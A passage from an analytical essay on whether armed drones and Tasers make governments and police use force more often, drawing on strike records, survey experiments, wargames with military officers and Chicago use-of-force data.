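Kreps and Lushenko reported three capture attempts compared with 200 drone strikes, which is the most direct evidence that drones displaced a milder option. US officials had reasons for attempting so few captures. The US had no troops in Pakistan's tribal areas who could make arrests, and Pakistan had protested furiously when American commandos crossed the border in September 2008. It was also unclear where the US would hold prisoners, because Obama had promised to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay. But the May 2011 commando raid on Osama bin Laden's house, deep inside Pakistan, showed that raids were possible when the target mattered enough. Officials did not think most targets were worth the risk.

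The word "feasible" in Obama's rules on capturing suspects left room for drones to make strikes more common. If the only alternative to a dangerous raid is to let a suspect go, a commander may accept the danger. If a drone could kill the suspect without risking American lives, the same raid begins to look reckless, and the commander can sincerely call capture unfeasible. Fewer and fewer captures then count as feasible, though the written standard stays the same.

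Ground raids can be deadlier for civilians than strikes, though. For 2017, Airwars' *Yemen* lists 127 confirmed air and drone strikes, which killed between three and ten civilians. Two US ground raids that year killed about 30, including at least ten children. One of those raids went badly wrong from the start, and two cases cannot establish an average. Still, they are a reason not to assume that each strike replaced a peaceful arrest.

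Based on the American record, I think drones did lower the threshold for using force, but mainly by letting the US fight for years in places where it would not have sent an army. Presidents, their rules, host governments and the movements of militants account for most of the year-to-year changes in the number of strikes within those campaigns.

### Other governments acquire drones

*Weapons of choice?* (Woodhams 2018), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, cited 2018 estimates that more than 20 states had armed drones. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 54 states in November 2026. MALE (medium altitude, long endurance) drones are large reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The list excludes one-way drones, which destroy themselves when they hit the target. Twenty-four of the states got their first armed drones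 from Turkey after the start of 2021. A few entries are doubtful. Jordan may have retired its drones, and contractors probably fly the ones in eastern Libya.

Many governments that own armed drones are not known to have used them in combat. The Maldives uses its TB2s to patrol the sea. Kazakhstan seems to have bought Chinese drones for prestige, and Drone Wars UK sees no sign that China, a leading exporter, has used its own in a conflict. These cases suggest that owning armed drones is not enough by itself to lower the threshold much. France, by contrast, carried out its first drone strike in Mali two days after its first test launch, but it had already been fighting there with soldiers and jets since 2013.

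Governments usually use armed drones against opponents who cannot shoot back. Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz expect drones to lower barriers to force mainly at home or in uncontested airspace, according to Stanford CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*. Ukraine's experience supports this view. Its TB2 drones hit many Russian vehicles in the first months of the 2022 invasion but had almost vanished from the front by that August. Ukrainian pilots and US officials doubted that Reaper drones would survive either.

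Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh is the best candidate for an interstate war that drones encouraged. Azerbaijan ordered TB2 drones in June and went to war that autumn. Its drones destroyed Armenian equipment worth about $1 billion. But the two sides had fought over the territory for three decades, including a four-day war in 2016, and Turkey gave Azerbaijan strong political support in 2020. Drones probably made the decision to go to war easier, though I doubt they caused it.

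Some analysts argue that drones lead governments facing rebellions to fight instead of negotiating. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Deadly skies* (2025) argues that Ethiopia's government found force more enticing than mediation once it had cheap drones. Zecharias Zelalem, an analyst writing for the same think tank, says that drones make governments surer of victory, in a passage quoted by Africa Defense Forum's *African militaries' growing drone use takes a heavy toll on civilians* (2025). Nearly half of the 943 drone deaths in Africa that Drone Wars UK had recorded for one study were in Ethiopia. The government signed a peace agreement with Tigray's leaders in November 2022, after drones had helped turn the war in its favour, so drones may have delayed a settlement until the government could dictate better terms, rather than prevented one. Fighting has continued in the regions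 of Amhara and Oromia.

Drone and air strikes killed 1,418 civilians in Africa in 2023, up from 149 in 2020, according to figures from the monitoring group ACLED in BNN Bloomberg (2024). The rise is good evidence that air attacks have become a greater danger to African civilians. But the figures include deaths from bombs dropped by crewed jets, and a large new war began in Sudan in 2023, so they are poor evidence about what governments would have done without drones.

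### Joining other countries' civil wars

A state that wanted to help one side in a foreign civil war once had to risk its own pilots or soldiers, or supply weapons and rely on that side to use them well. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that drones are a cheap third option that puts no crew at risk. Drones can also hide who is responsible. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports strong evidence that supplying states often operate the drones themselves, and notes that it is hard to establish who launched a given attack.

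Sudan's civil war, between the national army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, has drawn in outside powers on both sides despite a UN arms embargo. Schwartz and colleagues report that Iran and Egypt supplied drones to the army and that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) supplied Chinese-made ones to the paramilitaries. The UAE denies arming them, and Drone Wars UK is sceptical of the reports about Egypt. Few doubt that drones have harmed civilians. In 2026, Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* put the civilian toll from drones in Sudan at no fewer than 1,000 in five months.

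In Somalia the supplying states are more open. When UN investigators asked Turkey in 2023 whether it had broken sanctions by sending drones, Turkey answered that the aircraft were at its own base in Mogadishu, for its own use against terrorism. The UAE has carried out at least 19 strikes in support of Puntland. That count depends on Puntland's officials because the UAE does not announce its strikes.

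All these governments might have intervened anyway. Outside powers sent jets and soldiers into other countries' civil wars long before armed drones existed. Schwartz and colleagues point to the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, who failed in 2012 and 2013 without air support and captured two major cities in 2025 with the help of Rwandan drones. But Rwanda also sent several thousand troops, so it still risked a ground war. The argument that drones encouraged intervention is stronger for the Emirates in Sudan, since nobody expects them to send infantry to fight in Khartoum.

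Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, researchers at a German foreign policy institute, find that conditions in African wars rarely allow one side to gain a major strategic edge from drones. If both sides find sponsors to supply them, the war will probably last longer. In that case, a lower threshold for using force matters most after the first strike, because it prolongs fighting that might have ended in defeat or a deal.

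### Comparisons across countries

Statistical studies could in principle separate the effect of drones from the effect of the wars in which they appear, but few have tried to measure whether drone owners use force more often. In *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Hung (2024) examined whether small states with armed drones get into more or fewer international crises. The data cover pairs of states from 2000 to 2020 and record the years in which each pair had a crisis, which could be anything from a hostile threat to open war.

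Without drones, about 3.8 percent of these yearly observations involved a crisis. Drone possession added 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty) of the same size. After Hung controlled for wealth, military power, type of government and alliances, the estimate was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3. This null result rules out very little, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 3.6 points, which would mean that drones prevent almost every crisis, to a rise of about 5.4 points, which would mean that they more than double the number.

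The design has other limits, some of which Hung acknowledges. Dates of purchase are hard to find, so a state counts as having drones only from the year it first used them in an attack. A state that owns drones but hasn't attacked with them, such as the Maldives, would not count as an owner. The thesis also measures crises between states, while most governments with drones have used them against rebels and terrorists. Moral hazard could be common in those campaigns without appearing in Hung's data.

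Another difficulty is that security threats such as terrorism encourage governments to seek armed drones, as Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found in *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*. Governments facing such threats would probably use more force even without drones, so a simple comparison of owners with non-owners would wrongly attribute some of that force to the drones.

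The same three scholars tried to get round the problem in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (2022), a study of 18 countries. They compared changes within each country with changes elsewhere in the same years. Obtaining armed drones was associated with about six fewer terrorist attacks a year (a 35 percent reduction) and 31 fewer deaths (75 percent), according to their summary for the MIT Center for International Studies, although the size of the effect varies with the statistical method. By contrast, Gartzke and Walsh found in *The drawbacks of drones* (2022) that US strikes that killed militants in Pakistan led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities.

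Both studies matter for the total harm because they count violence that drones may prevent or provoke, but neither measures how often governments use force. To measure that across countries, researchers would need data on every air strike, raid and arrest, including those that drones replaced, and governments keep most of that secret.

### Precise attacks on civilian sites in Yemen

Precise weapons may tempt governments to attack more people they regard as enemies. *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, by Bales and Mutschler, describes a worse possibility, that governments use these weapons to harm civilians deliberately. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the UAE carried out more than 25,000 air raids against Yemen's Houthi movement between 2015 and 2022, mostly with crewed jets. According to the Yemen Data Project, over a third hit civilian sites, including farms,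 markets, fishing boats, hospitals and water works. Researchers could not identify the target in another 39 percent.

Bales and Mutschler argue that the coalition meant to make Houthi areas unliveable. They reason that carpet-bombing a well or a small bridge with unguided bombs would have been a waste, and that precision made such targets worth attacking. On this account, precision led to additional strikes, and it did not protect civilians because the operators were aiming at their water supply.

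Bales and Mutschler conclude that political systems, rather than precision, restrain the use of force. When Saudi and Emirati aircraft joined the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Syria, they worked under American targeting rules and kept more closely to military targets than in Yemen. Civilian targeting in Yemen also fell for a while after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, which brought closer international scrutiny, and it rose again when UN monitoring weakened.

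The evidence for their claim about restraint is better than the evidence about precision. The Syrian comparison is suggestive, but the Saudis had much less at stake in Syria than on their own border. Some hits on civilian sites in Yemen were surely mistakes, and the coalition has denied targeting civilians. Governments can also attack civilians on purpose without guided weapons, as Syria's air force did when it dropped crude barrel bombs on its own cities. Precision makes it easier to destroy a particular well or power station, but how often a government does so depends on whether anyone can hold it accountable.

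### The strikes on suspected drug boats

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Eleven people died, including two who had survived the first attack and were clinging to the wreck when a second attack killed them. By the end of the year the US had carried out more than 30 such strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, killing more than 100 people. The campaign continued into 2026.

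Before the strikes, the US had for decades treated suspected drug boats as a law enforcement matter. Coast Guard crews chased them, fired warning shots, shot out their engines from helicopters if they did not stop, then boarded them and arrested the crew. This record clearly shows the alternative to a strike, which the record of the drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen does not. The Coast Guard kept intercepting boats in the eastern Pacific during the strikes, so arrest was still possible. After a strike in October 2025 left two survivors, the US picked them up and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of putting them on trial.

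The administration, which had designated several drug cartels as terrorist organisations, justified the killings by telling Congress in October 2025 that the US was in an armed conflict with them. On that view, the law of armed conflict allows the military to kill the crews without trying to arrest them. Most legal scholars who have commented reject this, because smuggling drugs is a crime and not an armed attack. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, described the strikes as extrajudicial killings and called for an end to them.

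New technology hardly explains the change. Reapers had been in service since 2007, but no president had used one to sink a drug boat. The military also used crewed aircraft, such as the AC-130 gunship, that face little threat from a smuggler's speedboat. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a simpler explanation the day after the first strike: "Instead of interdicting it, on the president's orders, we blew it up."

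Drones did help the campaign to continue. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them, with a possible extension of 30 days. As the deadline approached, the administration argued that the boat strikes were not hostilities and so did not need a vote in Congress, partly because drones carried out most of the strikes from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. Obama's lawyers had made a similar argument about the bombing of Libya in 2011.

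## What do experiments and wargames show about the choice to use drones?

Strike records show what governments did with drones, but not what the same officials would have done in the same crisis without them. An experiment can supply part of that comparison. A researcher writes one crisis, changes only the weapon, and gives each version to a different, randomly chosen group of people. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference in their answers comes from the weapon. These experiments are less realistic than actual decisions about force because a survey respondent's mistake doesn't kill anyone.

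### One mission, three ways to carry it out

*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) tested whether the use of drones affected military officers' advice on launching an attack. The participants were 78 US officers recruited at two Air Force staff colleges. They read that a rival state had started to develop chemical weapons and had threatened its neighbours with them, and that the United States planned to destroy the weapons factory. Depending on the version, the attack would use special operations troops, crewed bombers or drones. In every version, the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the US force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success. The officers then advised whether to launch. A separate sample of 303 members of the American public answered a similar question.

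| Force sent | Officers who would launch | Plausible range for such officers | Members of the public who would launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1–28% | 62 of 102 (61%) |
| Crewed bomber | 8 of 26 (31%) | 15–52% | 50 of 96 (52%) |
| Drone | 17 of 27 (63%) | 43–80% | 60 of 105 (57%) |

Every officer faced the same threat, so this study is about as close as anyone has come to directly measuring a threshold for using force. Twice as many officers would launch the mission with a drone as with a bomber. The groups were tiny, so the ranges around these figures are wide, but the officers' written reasons are consistent with them. A third of the officers offered the drone mentioned the low risk to US forces, while none of those offered the bomber or ground troops did. Sixty percent of those offered ground troops called the mission too risky or too unlikely to succeed, compared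 with 19 percent of those offered the drone, although they had all read the same odds.

But the gap probably overstates how much drones increase the use of force. Officers could only approve or reject the plan, and those who rejected it did not always oppose an attack. One Air Force major who turned down the bomber suggested waiting, or sending a drone or a cruise missile instead. Even if that major had no drone, the factory might still have been hit. More than a third of the officers who were offered a drone also refused to launch. One officer who worried about failure said a botched attack could provoke the chemical weapons use it was meant to prevent.

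The public's answers hardly depended on the weapon, and the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Lin-Greenberg suspects that people who would never have to order an attack, or answer for a failed one, did not think hard about the risks. He therefore ran a second survey, asking 1,609 Americans the more natural question of whether they approved of the government's plan. This time he also varied the chance of success.

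| Force sent | Approve when success is unlikely | Approve when success is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 40% | 77% |

Drones were now clearly the most popular choice, but the likelihood of success affected approval more. Switching from ground troops to a drone raised approval by about 24 points in each column, while making a drone mission likely to succeed raised it by 37 points. More people approved of a crewed mission that would probably succeed than of a drone mission that would probably fail.

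This also limits what the officers' answers can show, because Lin-Greenberg told them that the mission had the same chance of success whichever force carried it out. Drones are fairly easy to shoot down, so a commander who badly needs to destroy a defended factory may still prefer the bomber. The assumption of equal success is most realistic against opponents with no air defences, the usual targets of armed drones.

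Surveys also leave out the discussion through which military staffs usually make decisions. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran a wargame in which seven teams of people with military experience planned a reconnaissance flight along a hostile state's border. They could send a crewed plane or a Predator drone with similar cameras. Six teams sent only the drone. One pilot joked, "Who do you write a letter to if a drone is shot down?" The seventh team sent both, after a Special Forces veteran argued that pilots notice things a camera misses. The game shows that officers readily substitute drones for crewed aircraft, but not that they would fly more missions, because no team could choose not to fly.

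### Do drones make the public careless?

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones create moral hazard, meaning that people stop asking if an attack is necessary once nobody on their own side can die in it. Approval of a drone strike would not be enough to show this, since there is nothing careless about wanting to spare a pilot. Their finding that drones do not create moral hazard among Americans rests on an experiment with about 1,150 people. Each read a news story about a US plan to help Iraqi soldiers defend a bridge against militants. Depending on the version, the attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and the defence secretary thought the alternatives to American intervention were either likely or unlikely to work.

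Support fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when participants read that the alternatives were likely to work, whatever the weapon. Participants also did not think that drones were more likely to succeed than aircraft or troops.

The alternatives in the story, though, were dropping weapons to the Iraqi soldiers or flying in more Iraqi troops, neither of which is much like diplomacy. A reader who preferred those options was choosing for Iraqis to do the fighting, which also passes the risk to someone else. The experiment is good evidence that Americans do not want their own forces to attack needlessly, even with drones, but much weaker evidence that they would choose talks over a drone strike.

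In other experiments in the same book, drones raised public support for attacks moderately, and about 20 to 40 percent of people opposed a drone operation whatever its purpose. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that a shift of this size will not change the decision of a leader who is determined to fight, but could make drones attractive to one who is not strongly committed. A lower threshold matters most for undecided leaders, because determined ones would have attacked anyway.

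### Precision and regret

The same researchers tested whether precise weapons make people less tolerant of civilian deaths. In 2013 they had Americans read about a planned attack on insurgents' hideouts near homes in Pakistan. In one version, a drone would fire accurate missiles, and 3 percent of the people killed in similar strikes had been civilians. A second version gave the same figure for precise missiles fired from crewed aircraft. In two others, aircraft would drop bombs from high altitude, and civilians had made up 35 percent of the dead in one version and 50 percent in the other. Everyone then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

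People who had expected a precise attack were more surprised and more disappointed. On a five-point scale, satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points among those who had read about precise missiles, whether a drone or a crewed aircraft fired them, and barely changed among those who had read about bombs. Readers of the drone story wanted to pay the victims' families about $30,000 on average, compared with about $27,000 in the other groups, but were no more likely than readers of the bombing stories to think an apology important.

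Walsh and Schulzke explain this by counterfactual thinking, which means judging an outcome against what might have happened instead. Wind or cloud, which nobody can control, can send an unguided bomb astray. But a drone's crew can watch a house for hours and call off the strike, so people can easily imagine the civilians surviving.

This supports the argument that precision raises expectations. But people backed the precise attacks more strongly than the bombing before they learned the outcome, and regret came only after they learned of the deaths. For regret to prevent a strike, a leader has to foresee that regret, and the public has to hear about the dead.

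In another of their experiments, people supported a planned attack less if it exposed civilians to unnecessary danger, and less still if they read that it broke international law. This held even when the targets directly threatened the United States. An officer who ignores a drone's ability to wait for a safer moment may therefore lose public support if the public knows a safer one was available.

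### What teams did when they lost an aircraft

Having no crew makes a drone easier to send, but it may also make its loss easier to accept. If so, drones could lead to more confrontations but fewer wars. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tests this with what Lin-Greenberg calls comparative wargames. These randomly assign players to scenarios that differ in one fact, as in an experiment, and let the researcher follow the argument that led to each decision, as in a case study.

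The 28 players had military experience, and half knew air defence or drone operations. They formed seven teams, each acting as a US planning staff. In the scenario, the invented state of Katunia has a border dispute with Dakastan, a US ally. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls on Katunia's side. Four teams read that the US had lost a Predator drone, and three read that it had lost a crewed MC-12 plane and the four Americans on board. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan, while an observer took notes.

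None of the four teams that lost a drone attacked Katunia. They recommended diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a display of air power near the border. An army officer on one team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Another team had agreed to destroy the missile site before it settled on the display of air power.

All three teams that had lost a crew planned military strikes, although one meant to hit only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two were ready to send troops into Katunia for the remains. "The gloves are off," said an army colonel. Even these teams tried to limit the fighting, for example by targeting aircraft hangars instead of places where many people might die.

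Only seven teams took part, but the split between the two groups was complete. If three of the seven would have struck whichever aircraft they lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be assigned to the crewed group. A larger problem is that the two versions differed in more than the type of aircraft, because four people also died in one of them.

Lin-Greenberg separated the two with a survey of the same 78 officers who had judged the chemical weapons mission. They read that a rival had shot down a US aircraft on a routine flight in international airspace. The aircraft was either a large reconnaissance drone (the Global Hawk) or a crewed spy plane (the U-2). He also varied what happened to the U-2's pilot. The figures below combine officers who chose a show of military force with those who chose an air strike on the missile site.

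| Aircraft lost | Officers who chose a military response |
|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| U-2, pilot captured | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Global Hawk drone | 7 of 19 (37%) |

Deaths clearly affect how officers respond. Only three officers account for the difference between responses to losing a drone and losing a plane whose pilot was rescued, which is too few to rely on. But the later article reports the same pattern in a survey of 158 officers, who wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even if the pilot survived. Attacking a plane with someone inside may show a willingness to kill, whether or not the pilot dies.

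### Two shootdowns in 2015 and one in 2019

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, bombed a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed economic sanctions. The two incidents involved the same governments and happened weeks apart, so the presence of a pilot explains the different responses better than most alternatives. Russia could also deny owning the drone, which is much harder when a pilot has been killed or captured. Even so, the loss of the jet did not lead to war between Russia and Turkey.

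In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk worth about $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," said Donald Trump, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He said he had called off air strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, because an estimated 150 deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The lack of a crew made restraint easier, but the strikes still nearly went ahead.

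### Drones also draw fire

Officers have less reason to hold their fire if they expect a rival to tolerate the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg tested this by asking the 78 officers about an armed enemy aircraft approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. Fifty-one percent said they would shoot it down if it was a drone, compared with 10 percent if it was a crewed jet. Among the public, 36 percent would shoot down the drone and 9 percent the jet.

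Wargame teams reasoned differently about similar intruding aircraft depending on whether there was a pilot aboard. Those facing a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or had a broken radio, and they planned to escort it away. Most teams facing a drone soon assumed the worst and skipped steps such as warning shots. A fighter pilot on one of these teams reasoned that nobody in a drone would see the shots. NATO countries appear to make the same distinction. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, they typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, they intercepted the jets without shooting them down.

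Lin-Greenberg sees little danger in this, since the owner of a lost drone tends not to retaliate. But his figures suggest that the lower rate of retaliation may not offset the higher rate of shootdowns. Suppose that 100 drones and 100 crewed jets intrude on a rival, and that both sides behave like the officers in the surveys. The rival shoots down 51 drones and 10 jets. If every downed jet's pilot dies, the owners respond with military force to 81 percent of the jet losses, or about 8 times. They respond this way to 37 percent of the drone losses, or about 19 times. In this example, a drone flight is more than twice as likely as a jet flight to end in a military response, even though each drone shootdown is less likely to provoke one.

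This is a crude calculation. The intruder in one survey was armed and threatening, while the lost aircraft in the other was unarmed and had broken no rule, so its owner had more reason to be angry. The groups were also small, and the responses to drone losses were milder on average. But the calculation shows why restraint after a shootdown is not enough to establish whether drones make a crisis safer.

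### More conflicts, but milder ones?

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) combines the experiments with historical cases and concludes that drones lead governments to use force in more situations, but that these confrontations seldom grow into wider war. The book calls this "more but milder conflicts" (quoted by Lucas Schleusener in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Center for International Policy). It gives three reasons for the limited escalation: drones gather intelligence that can head off a more serious clash, drone attacks offend a state's honour less, and leaders retaliate less when they lose a drone.

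Iran's behaviour towards Pakistan illustrates both parts of the claim. Iran rarely violated Pakistan's airspace when it had only crewed aircraft, although it had hundreds of them. As its drone fleet grew, it sent several across the border in 2017. Pakistan shot one down that June, and Iran made no public comment.

The publisher says that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. Lin-Greenberg is more careful, calling the trends "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and warning that leaders might use drones against targets that provoke a major response. In January 2020, for example, a US drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops in response. The restraint in the wargames followed the loss of a drone, so it doesn't show that states would hold back after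 a drone killed someone important.

A drone's purpose can also be unclear. Sending a crew suggests that a government cares enough to risk lives, while a drone might be a probe, an accident or the start of an attack. In the intruder survey, 59 percent of the officers facing a drone cited its hostile intent or the need to defend the base as the reason for their choice, compared with 36 percent of those facing a jet that behaved identically. Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann warned in 2016 that governments had no clear policies for responding to each other's drones, and that the resulting misunderstandings could cause escalation.

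Other governments may be less restrained than American officers when they lose a drone. Everyone in the experiments came from a country that can easily replace a Predator, and Lin-Greenberg expects states with small fleets to tolerate fewer losses. The Russian and Iranian cases suggest that other countries also show restraint, but they are only a handful of incidents. The wargames also ended after one move, and Katunia, the scripted opponent, could not retaliate. They therefore show how the teams would first respond, but not whether a series of responses would escalate.

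Many small confrontations can also add up to a larger risk. If two rivals had 10 clashes a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of war in a given year would be about 18 percent. If drones halved the risk per clash but raised the number of clashes to 40, that chance would rise to about 33 percent. Researchers have some evidence on how dangerous each clash is, but very little on how many more clashes drones cause.

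"Milder" here describes relations between states, and a conflict that is mild in this sense can still kill many people. The United States carried out hundreds of strikes in Pakistan without the two countries going to war. Because the campaign did not escalate, it could continue for years, and the death toll kept rising. Schleusener objects that voters in a democracy feel little of the effect of such a campaign, so leaders face less pressure to justify each use of force.

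## Did Tasers replace police shootings or add to the use of force?

Police forces provide better evidence than armies on whether less-lethal weapons add to the use of force. In a large city, officers use force thousands of times a year and usually have to file a report each time. The number of US law enforcement agencies that gave Tasers to officers rose from about 500 in 2000 to more than 17,000 by 2013, according to Sierra-Arévalo (2019), in *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*. Several large police departments bought more Tasers, arguing that officers who carried them would shoot fewer people.

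### Chicago gives Tasers to patrol officers

Chicago's police department bought its first Tasers in 2004 and gave them only to sergeants and field training officers. In March 2010 it issued about 400 more to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car. Ba and Grogger studied the change using 36,112 reports of force from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 3,678 involved a Taser and 733 involved a firearm.

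Crime and police tactics may also have changed around March 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison of patrol officers would be misleading. Ba and Grogger used difference-in-differences to account for this. They took the change in force among patrol officers and subtracted the change over the same period among sergeants (a group that here includes the training officers), who had Tasers all along. The sergeants' change is an estimate of how patrol officers' use of force would have changed without Tasers. This works only if force in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, as it roughly did before 2010. Because patrol officers may have called sergeants to bring a Taser to an incident, the sergeants' figures include only incidents they handled without patrol officers.

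| Monthly incidents per 100 officers | Jan 2005–Feb 2010 | Mar 2010–Aug 2012 | Sept 2012–Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

In the first two and a half years, the rate for patrol officers rose by 0.53 and the rate for sergeants by 0.25. The difference, about 0.28, is the estimated effect of the Tasers, or roughly three more incidents a year for every 100 officers. That is an increase of just over 10 percent. If Tasers had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the finding is suggestive but not firm.

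Taser incidents rose by 0.52 over the same period, again relative to sergeants, so a little over half of them were additional uses of force. The margin of error is wide enough that the true share could be anywhere from none to all. The force that Tasers replaced was mostly mild. Minor force, such as holds, fell by about a quarter, and intermediate force, such as pepper spray and police dogs, fell by about 9 percent. Major force, such as punches and baton blows, hardly changed. Firearm incidents rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance.

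Chicago's officers do not have to report an encounter with little or no force unless the person is hurt or claims to be, so most people whom officers talked into cooperating are missing from the data. If an officer used a Taser on someone they would otherwise have talked into cooperating, the records would show only an extra incident.

### After the retraining

In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and required officers to be certified to use it. The manufacturer had rewritten its training materials since the 2010 rollout, and the newer course covered the risks to the heart and breathing, the people most likely to be harmed, and officers' personal liability for excessive force. Taser use then fell abruptly by about half, among sergeants as well as patrol officers.

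The whole force changed weapons and training at the same time, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the new weapon model may explain some of the drop. Still, such a large, sudden drop suggests that many of the earlier uses were optional.

Ba and Grogger estimate that in this second period Tasers reduced patrol officers' total use of force by about 0.37 incidents per 100 officers a month, or 14 percent. Tasers now replaced both milder and harsher force, but did not measurably replace firearms. This estimate deserves more caution than the first because patrol officers' rate was 2.63, slightly higher than before they had Tasers. The method yields a reduction only because the sergeants' rate kept rising.

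Sergeants are also a doubtful comparison group after 2012 because the retraining changed their behaviour too. Their Taser use fell by 0.29 incidents per 100 officers a month, while their use of intermediate force rose by the same amount. If they were replacing Tasers with pepper spray and similar force, their figures no longer show what patrol officers would have done without Tasers. It is safer to conclude that patrol officers who had Tasers and the newer training used force about as often as they had before they got Tasers.

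### Who became safer

The Chicago reports also record whether each incident injured anyone. Ba and Grogger sorted the incidents by the most serious force that officers used.

| Most serious force used | Incidents that injured police | Incidents that injured civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Minor force | 17% | 12% |
| Intermediate force | 26% | 22% |
| Taser | 17% | 37% |
| Major force | 54% | 41% |
| Firearm | 27% | 58% |

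An officer who uses a Taser instead of fists or a baton is much less likely to get hurt. The person they use it on is only slightly less likely to get hurt, and is more likely to get hurt than someone officers pepper-spray. At these rates, total civilian injuries would rise if more than one in ten Taser uses were additional uses of force, even if all the others replaced major force. But the comparison is rough, because officers tend to use different kinds of force on different people, and the city withheld the severity of injuries, so minor and serious injuries count equally.

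Overall, officers were less likely to be injured in each incident after Tasers arrived, and after 2012 the total number of police injuries fell by about a quarter. Civilian injuries did not change measurably, either per incident or in total. In the first period, officers' risk fell, civilians' risk did not, and force became more frequent, which is what moral hazard would produce. The officers may not have seen it that way, though, because many believe that Tasers protect suspects too, as a police lieutenant told Sierra-Arévalo.

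Most other American studies are more favorable to the Taser. Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, led a study of more than 24,000 incidents at 12 agencies. It found that using a Taser or similar device reduced a suspect's odds of injury by 70 percent, according to Bulman's *Police Use of Force*. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Use of Force, Tasers and Other Less-Lethal Weapons* (2011), a summary of the same research, gives that figure in one place and "almost 60 percent" in another. At individual agencies, the odds fell by almost 90 percent in Miami-Dade and by 48 percent in Seattle, but did not change in Richland County, South Carolina.

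Studies of this kind compare incidents in which officers had already used force, so they can make Tasers look safer than they are. For example, a department might record 100 uses of force a year, 30 of which injure someone. After it issues Tasers, its officers also use them on 50 people whom they would previously have persuaded to comply without force, and injure 10 of them. The share of incidents that cause an injury falls from 30 to 27 percent, although 10 more people are hurt.

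Orlando's figures are more encouraging because they cover total injuries. After police there began using Tasers in 2003, use-of-force incidents increased, but monthly suspect injuries fell significantly and the injury rate dropped by more than half. This is the clearest police example of force becoming more frequent while total harm falls, although a before-and-after comparison of one city cannot rule out other causes. In Austin, both incidents and injuries fell, but it is unclear whether the city counted incidents or the officers involved in them.

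The findings also depend on what counts as an injury. Taser darts pierce the skin, but researchers usually don't count these punctures. One study that Ba and Grogger cite found that Tasers injured 81 percent of suspects with the punctures included and 32 percent without them.

Tasers can cause serious harm, though rarely. In a study of 962 Taser uses by six police departments, 99.7 percent of the people shocked had mild injuries or none. But *Taser Devices*, an undergraduate thesis by Podratsky (2022), cites a Reuters count of more than 1,000 deaths following Taser use, with the Taser named as a contributing cause in 153. If Tasers did not prevent many shootings, those deaths would be a strong argument against them.

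### Did officers shoot fewer people?

A training-ground experiment suggests that Tasers might replace some police shootings. Researchers gave 32 police officers their usual weapons and another 32 the same weapons plus a Taser, then put them through staged encounters. When the threat was potentially lethal, 17 officers without Tasers used their firearms, compared with 7 with them. No officer used a firearm against low or moderate resistance. But the staged threats were harmless, and an officer who relies on a Taser in training may not do so against a real knife.

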